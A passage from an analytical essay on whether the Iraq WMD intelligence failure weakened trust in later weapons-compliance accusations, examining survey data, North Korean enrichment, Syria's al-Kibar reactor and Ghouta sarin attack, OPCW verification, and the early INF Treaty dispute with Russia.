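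An accuser's record affects belief when the audience has to rely on the accuser's word, and it matters less the more of the accusation others can check themselves. The IAEA could examine the Niger documents, so it did not need to judge how honest the United States was to discover that they were forged.

### Two theories of credibility

Political scientists disagree about whether governments judge a state's claims by its past honesty. Anne Sartori argues that they do. *The Might of the Pen* (2003) models diplomacy as "cheap talk", meaning statements a state can make without giving anything up. If two states dealt with each other only once, such statements would be worthless, because each state would say whatever helped it. But states deal with each other repeatedly and in different situations, so a state that lies today may not be believed in a later dispute that matters more. This gives it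 a reason to be honest most of the time, and gives others a reason to listen. Sartori's book *Deterrence by Diplomacy* uses the same argument to explain how states can sometimes prevent attacks with words alone.

In her model, a state caught bluffing communicates less effectively and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future. Applied to Iraq, the theory predicts that audiences doubted American accusations more in the years just after 2003, and that trust recovered later if the United States was honest. The prediction is strongest for audiences that thought Washington had lied, but an audience that cannot tell an honest mistake from a bluff may punish both.

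Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thinks a country's past conduct has little effect on whether its threats are believed in a crisis. In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) examined how German leaders judged British and French threats in the 1930s, when Britain and France repeatedly gave way to Hitler. He found that German leaders believed the threats when the military balance favored Britain and France, and dismissed them when it shifted toward Germany. If reputation had mattered most, each concession should have made the next threat less believable. Press concluded that leaders judge threats by the current stakes and balance of forces. In a comment reproduced by Marquez (2014) on Dartmouth's website, he said that when a country has the power to carry out a threat and an interest in doing so, the threat "will be believed even if the country has bluffed in the past".

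In Press's view, the false accusation should have done little lasting damage to the credibility of American threats. If other states took those threats less seriously after 2003, he would look first at how many American troops were unavailable because they were in Iraq.

Both scholars were mainly explaining threats. *Calculating Credibility* (2006), a joint review of their books, introduces the subject with the Cold War problem of making nuclear retaliation believable. A threat concerns what the speaker will do, while a compliance accusation concerns what someone else has done. The difference matters because the invasion of Iraq could have made American threats more credible and American accusations less so. For example, a government might be sure that Washington would bomb a suspected weapons plant and still doubt that the plant made weapons.

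Press did not apply his theory to accusations, but it can be extended to them. An audience would then judge each accusation by whether the accused state had the ability and a motive to build the weapon, and whether the accuser had something to gain from making the claim. It would give little weight to the Iraq failure. Sartori's theory implies that the same accusation, with the same evidence and the same interests at stake, would have persuaded more people in 2002 than in 2004.

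### What people concluded in 2004

The best early survey of foreign opinion after the failure is the Pew Research Center's *A Year After Iraq War* (2004), which concluded that the war had undermined American credibility abroad. Interviewers questioned people in nine countries between 19 February and 3 March 2004, about a month after David Kay said that the prewar assessments were almost all wrong. One question was why American and British leaders had claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. People could answer that the leaders mostly "lied to provide a reason for invading Iraq" or that they "were themselves misinformed by bad intelligence". These two answers correspond closely to the inferences about motives and methods.

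| Country | Leaders mostly lied | People interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| France | 82% | 504 |
| Germany | 69% | 500 |
| Jordan | 69% | 1,000 |
| Turkey | 66% | 1,017 |
| Russia | 61% | 1,002 |
| Pakistan | 61% | 1,242 |
| Britain | 41% | 500 |
| United States | 31% | 1,000 |

The figure for Pakistan comes from PBS (2004). Morocco was the ninth country surveyed. Morocco, Britain and the United States were the only countries where no solid majority chose lying. The Pew Research Center put the margin of error at 5 percentage points for the three samples of about 500 people and 3.5 points for the others. The Pakistani sample was mostly urban, and the Moroccan sample was entirely urban.

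Half of French respondents, and between 40 and 44 percent in Turkey, Pakistan and Russia, thought the leaders had not only lied but had known that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Only 9 percent of Americans thought so. Nothing in the official inquiries supports this belief, but it gave the people who held it a reason to discount later accusations much more than one error would justify.

Americans and Britons were more forgiving, with 49 percent and 48 percent respectively blaming bad intelligence rather than lying. American opinion followed party lines, with 65 percent of Republicans choosing bad intelligence and 48 percent of Democrats choosing lying. Both groups were judging the same events, so some of the difference probably reflects what they already thought of President Bush.

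The Pew Research Center also asked whether the war had changed people's confidence that the United States was trustworthy. At least half of respondents in each of the eight foreign countries said they had less confidence; the share was 82 percent in Germany, 78 percent in France and 58 percent in Britain. When the survey came out, the former US secretary of state Madeleine Albright said it showed that American credibility "is sinking", according to RFE/RL (2004).

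These answers are weaker evidence about the effect of the missing weapons than they appear, because the question was about the whole war, which many people opposed for other reasons. It also asked people to report a change in their own opinion, and someone who had never trusted Washington could use the answer to complain about it. Britain is a better test because opinion there had been more favorable. British support for the decision to use force fell from 61 percent in May 2003 to 43 percent, and favorable views of the United States fell from 70 to 58 percent. But over those months the search for weapons was failing and the occupation was also going badly, and the survey cannot separate their effects.

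The change in Russian opinion fits Press's theory better than Sartori's. Although 61 percent of Russians thought the leaders had lied, favorable views of the United States rose by 11 points over the year, and support for the American campaign against terrorism rose from 51 to 73 percent. Russians who thought Washington had deceived the world about Iraq could still support it where they thought its interests matched their own.

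Other polls in 2004 show how much the results depended on the question. That February, Ipsos told people in eight countries that the American and British governments now saw little or no evidence of Iraqi weapons, then asked whether the United States should have stayed out of the war or whether there had been other reasons to fight. Roll Call's *International Opinion Remains Split Over War's Justification* (2004) reported that 66 percent of Americans said there had been other reasons and 32 percent said the United States should have stayed out. The question measured support for the war, and people could give either answer without trusting the government's next accusation.

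Many Americans did not accept that there had been an error, so it could not lower their trust in the accuser. Later that year, 54 percent still believed that Iraq had possessed WMD or a major program to build them, down from 60 percent in March, according to *Americans Continue to Believe Iraq Supported Al-Qaeda, Had WMD*, a report by PIPA, a University of Maryland polling program. In the same poll, 80 percent thought the administration was still saying that Iraq had had one or the other.

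### Trust in American intelligence since then

The longer-term effect on American opinion looks limited. Maxey (2025), in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force*, reviewed polls and earlier research on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. She found that Americans grew skeptical of the two wars but still supported broader international engagement.

Recent polls about the intelligence agencies seem to contradict one another because they ask different questions. *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)* (Busby, Nguyen and Slick, 2026) reports annual surveys sponsored by the University of Texas at Austin. In 2024, 62 percent of Americans called the agencies necessary and vital to protecting the country, while 80 percent rated them effective at discovering the plans of hostile governments, a task close to what a compliance accusation requires.

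But in YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 1,063 adult citizens, only 26 percent called the CIA trustworthy, while 36 percent called it untrustworthy. In June, Rasmussen Reports' *46% View CIA Favorably* reported that figure for likely voters. The samples and dates differ, so these figures can be compared only roughly. Still, someone could think that the CIA is good at finding things out but unreliable about what it tells the public.

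Fewer people now trust what the federal government as a whole says about foreign affairs. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a poll of 1,036 adults conducted between 29 July and 10 August, asked how much they trusted information from the federal government on various topics. On foreign affairs, 57 percent answered "only a little" or "not at all", up from 51 percent in 2024 and 46 percent in both 2019 and 2020. Another 13 percent trusted such information a great deal or quite a bit. The margin of error was 4.1 points, so the rise since 2020 is probably real, but the rise since 2024 is barely large enough to be convincing.

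Iraq does not explain this decline, most of which came more than fifteen years later. Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders (2026), in *Six in 10 Americans don’t trust what the federal government tells them*, report that distrust shifted with elections across the poll's topics. Republicans became more distrustful under President Biden and less so after Donald Trump returned to office, while Democrats did the reverse. The Texas surveys also show a strong partisan difference, and they found that the generations old enough to have followed the Iraq debate as adults were the most favorable to the agencies. About 70 percent of baby boomers and 68 percent of Generation X called them vital, against 52 percent of millennials, who were children or young adults in 2003.

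People can worry about an accused country even when they distrust the leader accusing it. In a February 2026 AP-NORC poll, about half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that Iran's nuclear program directly threatened the United States, Newsday reported. In the same poll, 55 percent had little or no trust in Trump's handling of relations with adversaries, according to AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump’s decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026).

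In AP-NORC's August poll, 71 percent of Americans also said that for information to seem factual, it was extremely or very important that it come with an explanation of how it was gathered. Governments that base an accusation on secret intelligence often cannot give that explanation, because it could expose an informant or show the accused which of its telephones are tapped.

Secrecy may sometimes help the accuser, however. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on "quasi-secrecy", the selective release of foreign policy secrets, for example through unnamed officials. Survey experiments give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story, so that any difference in their answers comes from the wording. The paper argues that unattributed disclosures can increase support for using force because people infer from them that the policy will succeed.

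That finding concerns support for force, and someone can expect an attack to succeed without believing the accusation behind it. A direct test of Iraq's influence would present the same new accusation to all participants and remind a randomly chosen half of what happened in 2003. If the reminded half believed the accusation less, the memory of Iraq would have caused the difference. But the result would apply to ordinary citizens reading a short text, and officials with their own intelligence services might react differently.

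### Citing Iraq and being moved by it

Governments do not take part in such experiments, so the usual evidence that the Iraq failure influences them is that they mention it. This evidence is poor because an accused state will deny the charge whether or not it is true, and the Iraq comparison gives it a respectable way to do so. Iran's use of the comparison therefore reveals very little about what anyone believes. An accused state's allies may also have decided to support it before they heard the evidence.

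Some governments were already cautious about weapons accusations before the Iraq failure. France, Russia, China and Germany all asked for inspectors to test Powell's evidence, before the search of Iraq had shown that it was wrong. If they responded to an accusation in 2010 in the same way, that would not show that the Iraq failure had made them more cautious.

The table uses the earlier illustration to show how likely three audiences should think the accused is to be guilty after hearing an accusation. The audiences differ in how suspicious they were of the accused beforehand. The accuser still charges 80 percent of guilty states.

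| Belief before the accusation | Accuser charges 10% of innocent states | 18%, after counting one error | 40%, after deciding it lies or uses bad methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 19% | 10% |
| 20% | 67% | 52% | 33% |
| 60% | 92% | 87% | 75% |

Suppose each audience supports action against the accused if it thinks guilt more likely than not. The audience that started at 5 percent would have refused even without Iraq, though it may cite Iraq as its reason and its trust in the accuser may really have fallen. The audience that started at 60 percent always agrees, even if it has become much more doubtful. Only the audience that started at 20 percent changes its decision because of Iraq, and only if it draws the harsher conclusion about the accuser.

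The Iraq intelligence failure can also influence a government that never mentions it. An ally that doubts an American accusation may ask for more evidence or raise a legal objection instead, because a public reminder of 2003 would offend Washington. Counting references to Iraq in speeches would therefore miss this ally's doubts, while including governments that would have rejected the accusation anyway.

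The most informative cases are those in which the Iraq failure gives a government reason to doubt an accusation but its interests favor accepting it. A rival's disbelief fits both Sartori's theory and Press's. Interests are a less convincing explanation when a close ally has good reason to accept an accusation and still hesitates. The British vote of 2013 on Syria is therefore stronger evidence than Russian or Iranian speeches. Records of private discussions would be stronger still if they showed that officials lowered their confidence in the intelligence before they settled on a policy. A change in what allies ask for would also be evidence, for example if a government that accepted an American summary in 2002 later insisted on seeing the original intercepts.

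## North Korea and Syria: accusations later supported by evidence

In early October 2002, as Congress debated war with Iraq, American diplomats accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium. The United States later accused Syria of building a nuclear reactor, killing its own citizens with nerve gas and hiding chemical weapons from inspectors. Evidence eventually supported the main part of each accusation, although the last confirmation about the reactor came eighteen years after the accusation. People who dismissed these accusations because of Iraq were mistaken.

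### North Korea's centrifuges

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. When James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, visited Pyongyang in October 2002, he told officials that the United States knew their country was working on uranium enrichment. His delegation understood the officials to have admitted it. North Korea later said they had only asserted a right to nuclear weapons.

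In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a centrifuge plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the IAEA's inspectors, announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and restarted its plutonium reactor. It tested its first bomb, which used plutonium, in October 2006.

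By then many people doubted the uranium charge. In June 2004 Zhou Wenzhong, a Chinese deputy foreign minister, told The New York Times that the United States had not produced convincing evidence that the program existed. China had reasons to be skeptical regardless of Iraq, because it was hosting talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons and a deal that covered only plutonium would have been easier to reach. In Foreign Affairs in early 2005, the American journalist Selig Harrison argued that the Bush administration had presented a worst case as fact, as it had with Iraq. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the 1994 agreement, and a former State Department colleague replied that the evidence of cheating was strong. Gallucci had good reason to want the agreement to survive, which makes his support for the charge more persuasive.

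The evidence of North Korea's centrifuge purchases was strong. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in 2006 that the nuclear engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied North Korea with nearly two dozen centrifuges. In 2003, European authorities had stopped a shipment of 22 tonnes of German aluminum tubes bound for the country. Their dimensions matched the outer casing of a known centrifuge design, whereas Iraq's tubes had matched a rocket. However, the purchases did not show that North Korea had built a centrifuge plant.

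In February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the senior US intelligence official for North Korea, told a Senate committee that the agencies had only "mid-confidence" that the program still existed, though they remained highly confident that North Korea had tried to acquire the technology. That month David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, which had publicized the dispute over Iraq's tubes, argued that the CIA had once again inferred a large plant from purchases of tubes.

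The agencies' new caution is better evidence of Iraq's influence than Zhou's remark, because the agencies were weakening their own claim. But the caution was also convenient, because Washington had reached a deal with North Korea two weeks before DeTrani testified. The deal concentrated on plutonium, and a firm charge about uranium would have made it harder to defend.

In June 2008 North Korea submitted a declaration that covered its plutonium and left uranium to a separate, confidential document. It also handed over about 18,000 pages of reactor records. The Washington Post reported that American scientists found particles of highly enriched uranium on the paper. The particles could have come from contaminated Pakistani equipment, so they did not prove that North Korea had enriched uranium itself.

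In November 2010, North Korea settled the question of whether it had a uranium enrichment program when it showed a centrifuge hall at its Yongbyon nuclear complex to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Hecker had expected a few small rows of machines but saw more than a thousand. His hosts said there were 2,000 and that the plant was making low-enriched uranium for a power reactor. They also said they had started building it in April 2009, after expelling foreign monitors from the site. Hecker estimated that, if its piping were rearranged, the plant could produce up to 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. He did not believe that anyone could have built it in eighteen months without years of earlier work elsewhere.

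The hall therefore supported the claim that North Korea had a secret enrichment program, but not the CIA's forecast. Nobody has shown that a plant was producing bomb material by the middle of the decade. One may have been, since outside analysts in 2018 identified another suspected enrichment site, at Kangson near Pyongyang, whose main building dates from the early 2000s. The doubters were right to question how far the program had advanced, but wrong to suggest that it might not exist.

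### The reactor at al-Kibar

In the spring of 2007 Israel showed the White House photographs taken inside a large building at al-Kibar, near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. The photographs appeared to show the core of a nuclear reactor similar to North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President Bush to bomb the site.

Bush explained his refusal in his memoir, *Decision Points*. The CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons program, because it had not found the other facilities a program would need, such as a plant for separating plutonium from used fuel. Bush told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons program. He offered diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Israel destroyed the building on 6 September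 2007.

Vice President Cheney had argued for an American strike on the Syrian reactor. In his memoir he recalled that when Bush asked a meeting of senior advisers who agreed with him, nobody raised a hand. He attributed their reluctance partly to the bad intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Cheney lost the argument, so he is not a neutral witness to his colleagues' motives, and they had other reasons for caution. American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Israel could carry out the strike. But the requirement Bush described was much stricter than the one he had applied in 2003, when he invaded Iraq over weapons that nobody had seen. He refused to bomb the Syrian building even though he had pictures of the reactor inside it.

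The Iraq intelligence failure probably influenced Bush's decision, even though none of the officials involved doubted that the reactor existed. The CIA separated what it could see from what it inferred, and Bush would not act on the inference alone.

US officials kept the matter secret for seven months and later said they had feared Syria might retaliate against Israel. On 24 April 2008 they released a video with the photographs. They said they had high confidence that North Korea had helped build the reactor but still had low confidence in a weapons program. They nevertheless believed the reactor was for weapons, because it had no equipment for generating electricity and was poorly suited to research.

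Syria denied the accusations. Its ambassador in Washington, Imad Moustapha, recalled Powell's images of Iraqi weapons and said he hoped Americans would be less gullible this time.

Syria cleared the ruins and put up another building before it let IAEA inspectors visit in June 2008. The inspectors still found many particles of chemically processed natural uranium. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*, Syria said the particles came from the munitions that destroyed the site. But uranium munitions normally contain depleted uranium, which has a different mix of isotopes. Syria refused to discuss the matter seriously after that one visit.

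In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board voted 17 to 6 the next month, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in breach of its obligations and report it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action. Both had their own reasons for opposing the referral, so their votes are poor evidence of what they believed about the building.

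Inspectors learned much more after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Earlier that year they had taken samples at three places thought to be connected with the reactor, and in 2025 the IAEA reported finding traces of uranium, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on 29 August 2026 inspectors saw excavated cooling pipes and structures at al-Kibar that were consistent with a reactor.

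The IAEA then dropped the qualifier "very likely". According to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), the agency told member states it could now establish that Assad's government had failed to report a reactor under construction, a plant for making fuel and a fuel storage site. Liechtenstein's *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) quotes Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, as saying the reactor's design was "very efficient in the production of fissile material" that could go directly into weapons.

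These findings confirm that the reactor existed and strengthen the suspicion about its purpose. They also identify where Syria made the fuel, which was missing from the earlier evidence. A bomb program would still have needed a plant to separate the plutonium, so the CIA's lower confidence about the reactor's purpose still looks reasonable.

### Ghouta and the public assessments

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-held area of suburbs around Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to nearly 1,500. Assad's government blamed the rebels, but Britain and the United States each published a short assessment within ten days that blamed Assad. Both governments knew that readers would compare these assessments with the claims about Iraq. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said the agencies had reviewed the evidence "more than mindful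 of the Iraq experience".

| | Iraq, 2002–2003 | Ghouta, August 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hidden stocks and programs that no outsider had seen | An attack with hundreds of victims, which residents had filmed |
| Evidence open to others | Intercepts, satellite pictures and drawings of trucks | More than a hundred videos, survivors, rocket parts and soil, which UN inspectors reached within a week |
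| Stated certainty | Officials said "we know" and "no doubt" | Britain said "highly likely". The United States said "high confidence", the strongest position short of confirmation |
| Admitted gaps | Mostly absent from the public versions | Britain had high confidence in everything except Assad's precise motive |
| What the public could not check | Informants' identities and most of the intercepts | Intercepts, and the methods behind the American death toll |

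Britain's assessment was a letter of a few pages from the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies. He wrote that at least 350 people had died and that there was no plausible alternative to government responsibility. The committee had looked for evidence that rebels possessed chemical weapons and found none it considered credible. Unlike the September 2002 dossier, the letter included a fact that did not fit its conclusion well, which was that nobody could see why Assad would order such a large attack just as UN inspectors arrived in Damascus.

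The Americans made bolder claims. They put the death toll at 1,429, including at least 426 children, without explaining how they had counted. They said satellites had detected rocket launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first reports of a chemical attack appeared online, and that a senior Syrian official had confirmed the attack in an intercepted conversation. As in 2003, readers had to trust the United States about the conversation, though not about whether a chemical attack had occurred.

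At least one detail in the American account was doubtful. In January 2014 Richard Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, and Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated that the larger rockets could fly only about two kilometres, too short a distance to have come from the center of the government-held area on the White House map. The calculation did not clear Assad, because the government also held positions closer to the targets.

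### The Commons vote

Prime Minister David Cameron recalled Parliament and asked it on 29 August to support a military response in principle. His motion required a second vote before British forces could take part in an attack. The House of Commons rejected it by 285 votes to 272. Cameron immediately ruled out British participation.

MPs talked about Iraq throughout the debate. Cameron said that the episode had "well and truly poisoned" the well of public opinion, but argued that Syria was different because nobody could seriously deny the attack. He conceded that it was not absolutely certain who was responsible. Ed Miliband, the Labour leader, said that evidence should come before the decision to act, and linked that rule to the lessons of Iraq. David Davis, a senior Conservative, warned that the intelligence might be wrong, as it had been before. Jack Straw, who had been foreign secretary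 in 2003, said that the failure over Iraq had raised the standard for justifying military action.

These speeches show that MPs remembered Iraq, but not how many voted differently because of it. At least two other explanations fit the result.

War-weariness is one explanation for the vote. A YouGov poll taken two days earlier found that about twice as many Britons opposed missile strikes as supported them. Many MPs who accepted that Assad was probably guilty asked what the strikes would achieve, whether they were legal and how Britain would avoid being drawn into the civil war. Better intelligence would not have answered these questions. Similarly, in a CNN poll that September, about eight in ten Americans thought Assad's government had used chemical weapons, but nearly six in ten did not want Congress to authorize a strike.

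Party politics is the other factor. Labour proposed an amendment that left open the use of force, provided that the UN inspectors had reported, the Security Council had voted and there was compelling evidence that Assad's government was responsible. The amendment lost by 332 votes to 220. Labour then voted against Cameron's motion, which also left open the use of force. About 490 of the 650 MPs supported one text or the other that evening, but neither passed.

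Labour's conditions partly reflected Iraq, because they would have prevented a repeat of the decision to invade before the inspectors had finished. But the inspectors could not have directly established who was guilty, because their mandate was to determine whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. Miliband may have sincerely wanted a slower process, or to avoid splitting his party, or both.

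A year later, in September 2014, the same House of Commons approved air strikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq by 524 votes to 43, so general weariness with war cannot explain both results. In 2014 the Iraqi government had asked for help, which simplified the legal argument, and Labour's leaders supported the motion. Islamic State was also publishing videos of its murders, so nobody needed secret intelligence to know that it existed. The comparison shows that MPs would approve military action when the legal and political conditions were right, but it cannot isolate the effect of their trust in intelligence.

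The margin was small enough that Iraq could have changed the result. Thirty Conservatives and nine Liberal Democrats, whose parties formed the governing coalition, voted against the motion. If seven of its opponents had switched sides, the government would have won by one vote. Davis's speech makes it plausible that distrust of intelligence moved a few of them. If it moved seven, it was decisive, but the same is true of any other reason that moved that many.

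Distrust of intelligence was probably not the main reason for the motion's defeat, since most speakers who opposed it did not argue that Assad was innocent. Iraq had a clearer effect on procedure. Tony Blair had let the Commons vote before the 2003 invasion, and Cameron felt obliged to follow that precedent. He also published the intelligence committee's letter and a summary of the legal case, and promised a second vote. Without Iraq, he might have ordered British forces to join a limited strike without asking Parliament.

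### What the UN mission found

The UN inspectors reported on 16 September, more than two weeks after the vote. Their leader was Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist who had worked for UNSCOM in Iraq. The team had interviewed survivors and medical workers, collected soil and rocket fragments, and taken blood from patients. About 85 percent of the blood samples tested positive for sarin. The inspectors found "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had carried sarin into Ghouta. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* quotes their conclusion that the attackers had used it against civilians "on a relatively large scale".

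Sellström's team published details of the rockets and the direction from which some had come, but it did not name the attackers. In February 2014 a separate UN commission of inquiry concluded that the perpetrators probably had access to the Syrian army's chemical stockpile. The evidence was strong by then, but it did not include physical proof that Assad's forces owned the rockets.

By the time the inspectors published their findings, an American attack had become less likely. Two days after the British vote, President Barack Obama had decided to ask Congress to approve a strike, but Congress never voted on it. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan, and Syria announced that it would join the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them.

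### Syria's 2013 declaration

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, had to check what Syria admitted owning. Syria handed over a series of documents and submitted its formal initial declaration on 23 October 2013, with help from OPCW experts, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships carried these out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria listed.

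That operation removed a real arsenal, but it showed only that Syria had given up what it had declared. In 2014 the OPCW created a Declaration Assessment Team to find out whether Syria's declaration was complete. The OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team* reports that the team made 25 visits to Syria, held more than 70 interviews and took over 160 samples, but obtained only about a hundred documents.

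The team could test Syria's claims by taking samples, without having to find a hidden weapon. A nerve agent breaks down into other chemicals, some of which have few other sources and can last for years on equipment or in soil. Inspectors wipe a surface or collect soil, and laboratories test for those chemicals. If they find traces of an agent that the state has not declared, the state has to explain how they got there.

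Syria initially declared four chemical warfare agents and added a fifth after talks with the OPCW, according to Al-Bab (2020), a website on Middle Eastern politics. Almost three years after the talks began, Syria still had not adequately explained traces of four agents that inspectors had found. In 2020 the inspectors also challenged Syria's claim that one plant had never made chemical weapons. Samples and other information indicated that people there had made nerve agents or loaded them into munitions.

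Such traces can show that a declaration is wrong, but not how much of an agent existed or whether any is left. The team needed production records and people who had worked in the program to establish that. Inspectors can question several former workers separately about the same site and compare their answers with purchase orders and laboratory results. If an official says a workshop was never used but a technician remembers filling bombs there, the inspectors know which documents to request. The method works badly when the government chooses the witnesses and says the documents no longer exist.

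Syria answered many of the team's questions by amending its declaration. By September 2021 it had made 17 amendments, and 20 issues were still open (Al-Bab, 2021). One issue concerned an underground site that Syria had declared as a former production facility. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had struck the site a month earlier, and the OPCW sent three letters about this. Even if the attack happened, it could also have been a convenient explanation for missing evidence.

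The strongest sign of an undeclared capability was the continued use of chemical weapons in Syria. In April 2020 an OPCW investigation found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah on two days in March 2017. If Syria had declared and surrendered all its sarin ingredients by 2014, its air force should have had no sarin in 2017. Syria had either kept some materials or secretly made more.

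The OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to disclose its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. When Syria did not comply, the treaty's members voted in April 2021 to suspend its voting rights, the first time they had punished a member in this way. Russia continued to defend Syria, and a Russian delegate told a UN meeting in December 2023 that Damascus had fully met its obligations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told 'Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies' Persist*. The OPCW had just held its first full consultations with Syria in more than two and a half years.

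Throughout this dispute, the OPCW said only that Syria's declaration "cannot be considered accurate and complete". It did not claim that Syria had a stockpile of a particular size. Blix had been equally careful about Iraq, but the American intelligence agencies had not.

### What emerged after Assad fell

Syria's new government invited the inspectors to places Assad's officials had never declared. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), which covers the month to 23 May, reports that Syria had declared 26 locations and that more than 100 others "may have been involved" in chemical weapons work. Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations since March 2025. Buried barrels at one site contained a chemical warfare agent, and a second round of samples revealed another agent. At least four of the locations they had visited might have belonged in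 the declaration.

In May 2026 an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs similar to those dropped on Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Ghouta in 2013. Arab 48's *سورية* (2026) gives these figures and also reports that Syria had detained 18 people for questioning about the program.

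The Ghouta-type munitions provided physical evidence, missing in 2013, that Assad's forces owned the kind of rocket used in the attack. This makes the claim that rebels carried it out much harder to defend. The new government has an obvious interest in blaming its predecessor, but OPCW inspectors saw the munitions themselves. Russia was not persuaded, and its delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and was too quick to assign blame, according to UN News' *Syria*.

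That month Syria amended the old declaration. It added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to Arab News. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014. Syria's mission had counted 12 more aerial bombs in May. The find was small compared with the 1,300 tonnes Syria declared in 2013, and some of the munitions were empty. The convention still counts empty bombs as chemical weapons if they were designed to carry chemical agents, so Assad's government was required to declare them.

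The discoveries continued in early November, when inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Ibrahim (2026) reported the find for Syria's state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

### Proving that a declaration is incomplete

Syria is the closest precedent for proving a declaration incomplete because inspectors had a formal list to test, spent years collecting evidence against it and eventually found things it had omitted. Iraq's declarations also contained falsehoods, but the search there did not find the arsenal the accusers had described. In North Korea and at al-Kibar, the accusers alleged secret programs, and inspectors had no detailed inventory of equipment to compare with what they found.

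A single undeclared item proves that a declaration is incomplete. Syria showed early on that its original declaration was incomplete, because the government admitted an omission each time it added something. It was harder to determine whether the omissions were trivial. A government in the middle of a civil war could honestly forget a laboratory or misreport a quantity, but it is much less likely to overlook a type of bomb that its air force was still dropping in 2017.

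Unlike the American claims about Iraq, the OPCW's case combined independent kinds of evidence that were unlikely to share the same error. Poor record-keeping might explain a wrong figure for how much sarin a plant had made, but not nerve agent residue in a plant that had supposedly never handled any. A contaminated sample might explain the residue, but not why a former employee remembered a secret workshop.

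Ten years of inspections under Assad did not reveal everything Syria had omitted from its chemical weapons declaration. The OPCW had enough evidence to reject the declaration but could not establish a correct one, because Assad's government controlled the sites, archives and witnesses and could delay a visit for months by refusing visas. In 2026 the OPCW still listed 19 of the 26 issues it had raised since 2014 as unresolved.

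Assad's fall also freed Syria from the cheater's dilemma that had discouraged Iraq from confessing. His successors could reveal the program without admitting a crime of their own, and their cooperation brought rewards. The OPCW's council restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, a day after the United States announced that it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to AP (2026).

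Syria's accounting of its chemical weapons remains incomplete despite the government's cooperation. In January 2026 inspectors learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Foreign Minister Asaad al-Shaibani said in October that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed many of the records, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. By then his government had given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents but still could not say how large the program had been.

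## Russia: the banned missile and the warning of invasion

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in late 2021 it warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. NATO took more than four years to endorse the accusation. France and Germany doubted the warning almost until the invasion began. No inspection body could settle either question. Inspections under the missile treaty had ended in 2001, so other governments had to rely on American intelligence and whatever their own services could find out.

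### What the treaty banned

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers. Despite the treaty's name, the ban also covered missiles with conventional warheads. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, so Russia could lawfully own a cruise missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres if it was launched from either of these.

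In 2014 the State Department accused Russia of violating its obligation not to possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched cruise missile of this range, but it did not name the missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* shows that public details emerged slowly. In 2016 the department added only that the missile met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. On 29 November 2017 Christopher Ford, a White House official, identified it as the 9M729, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Another year passed before the government publicly explained how Russia had tested it.

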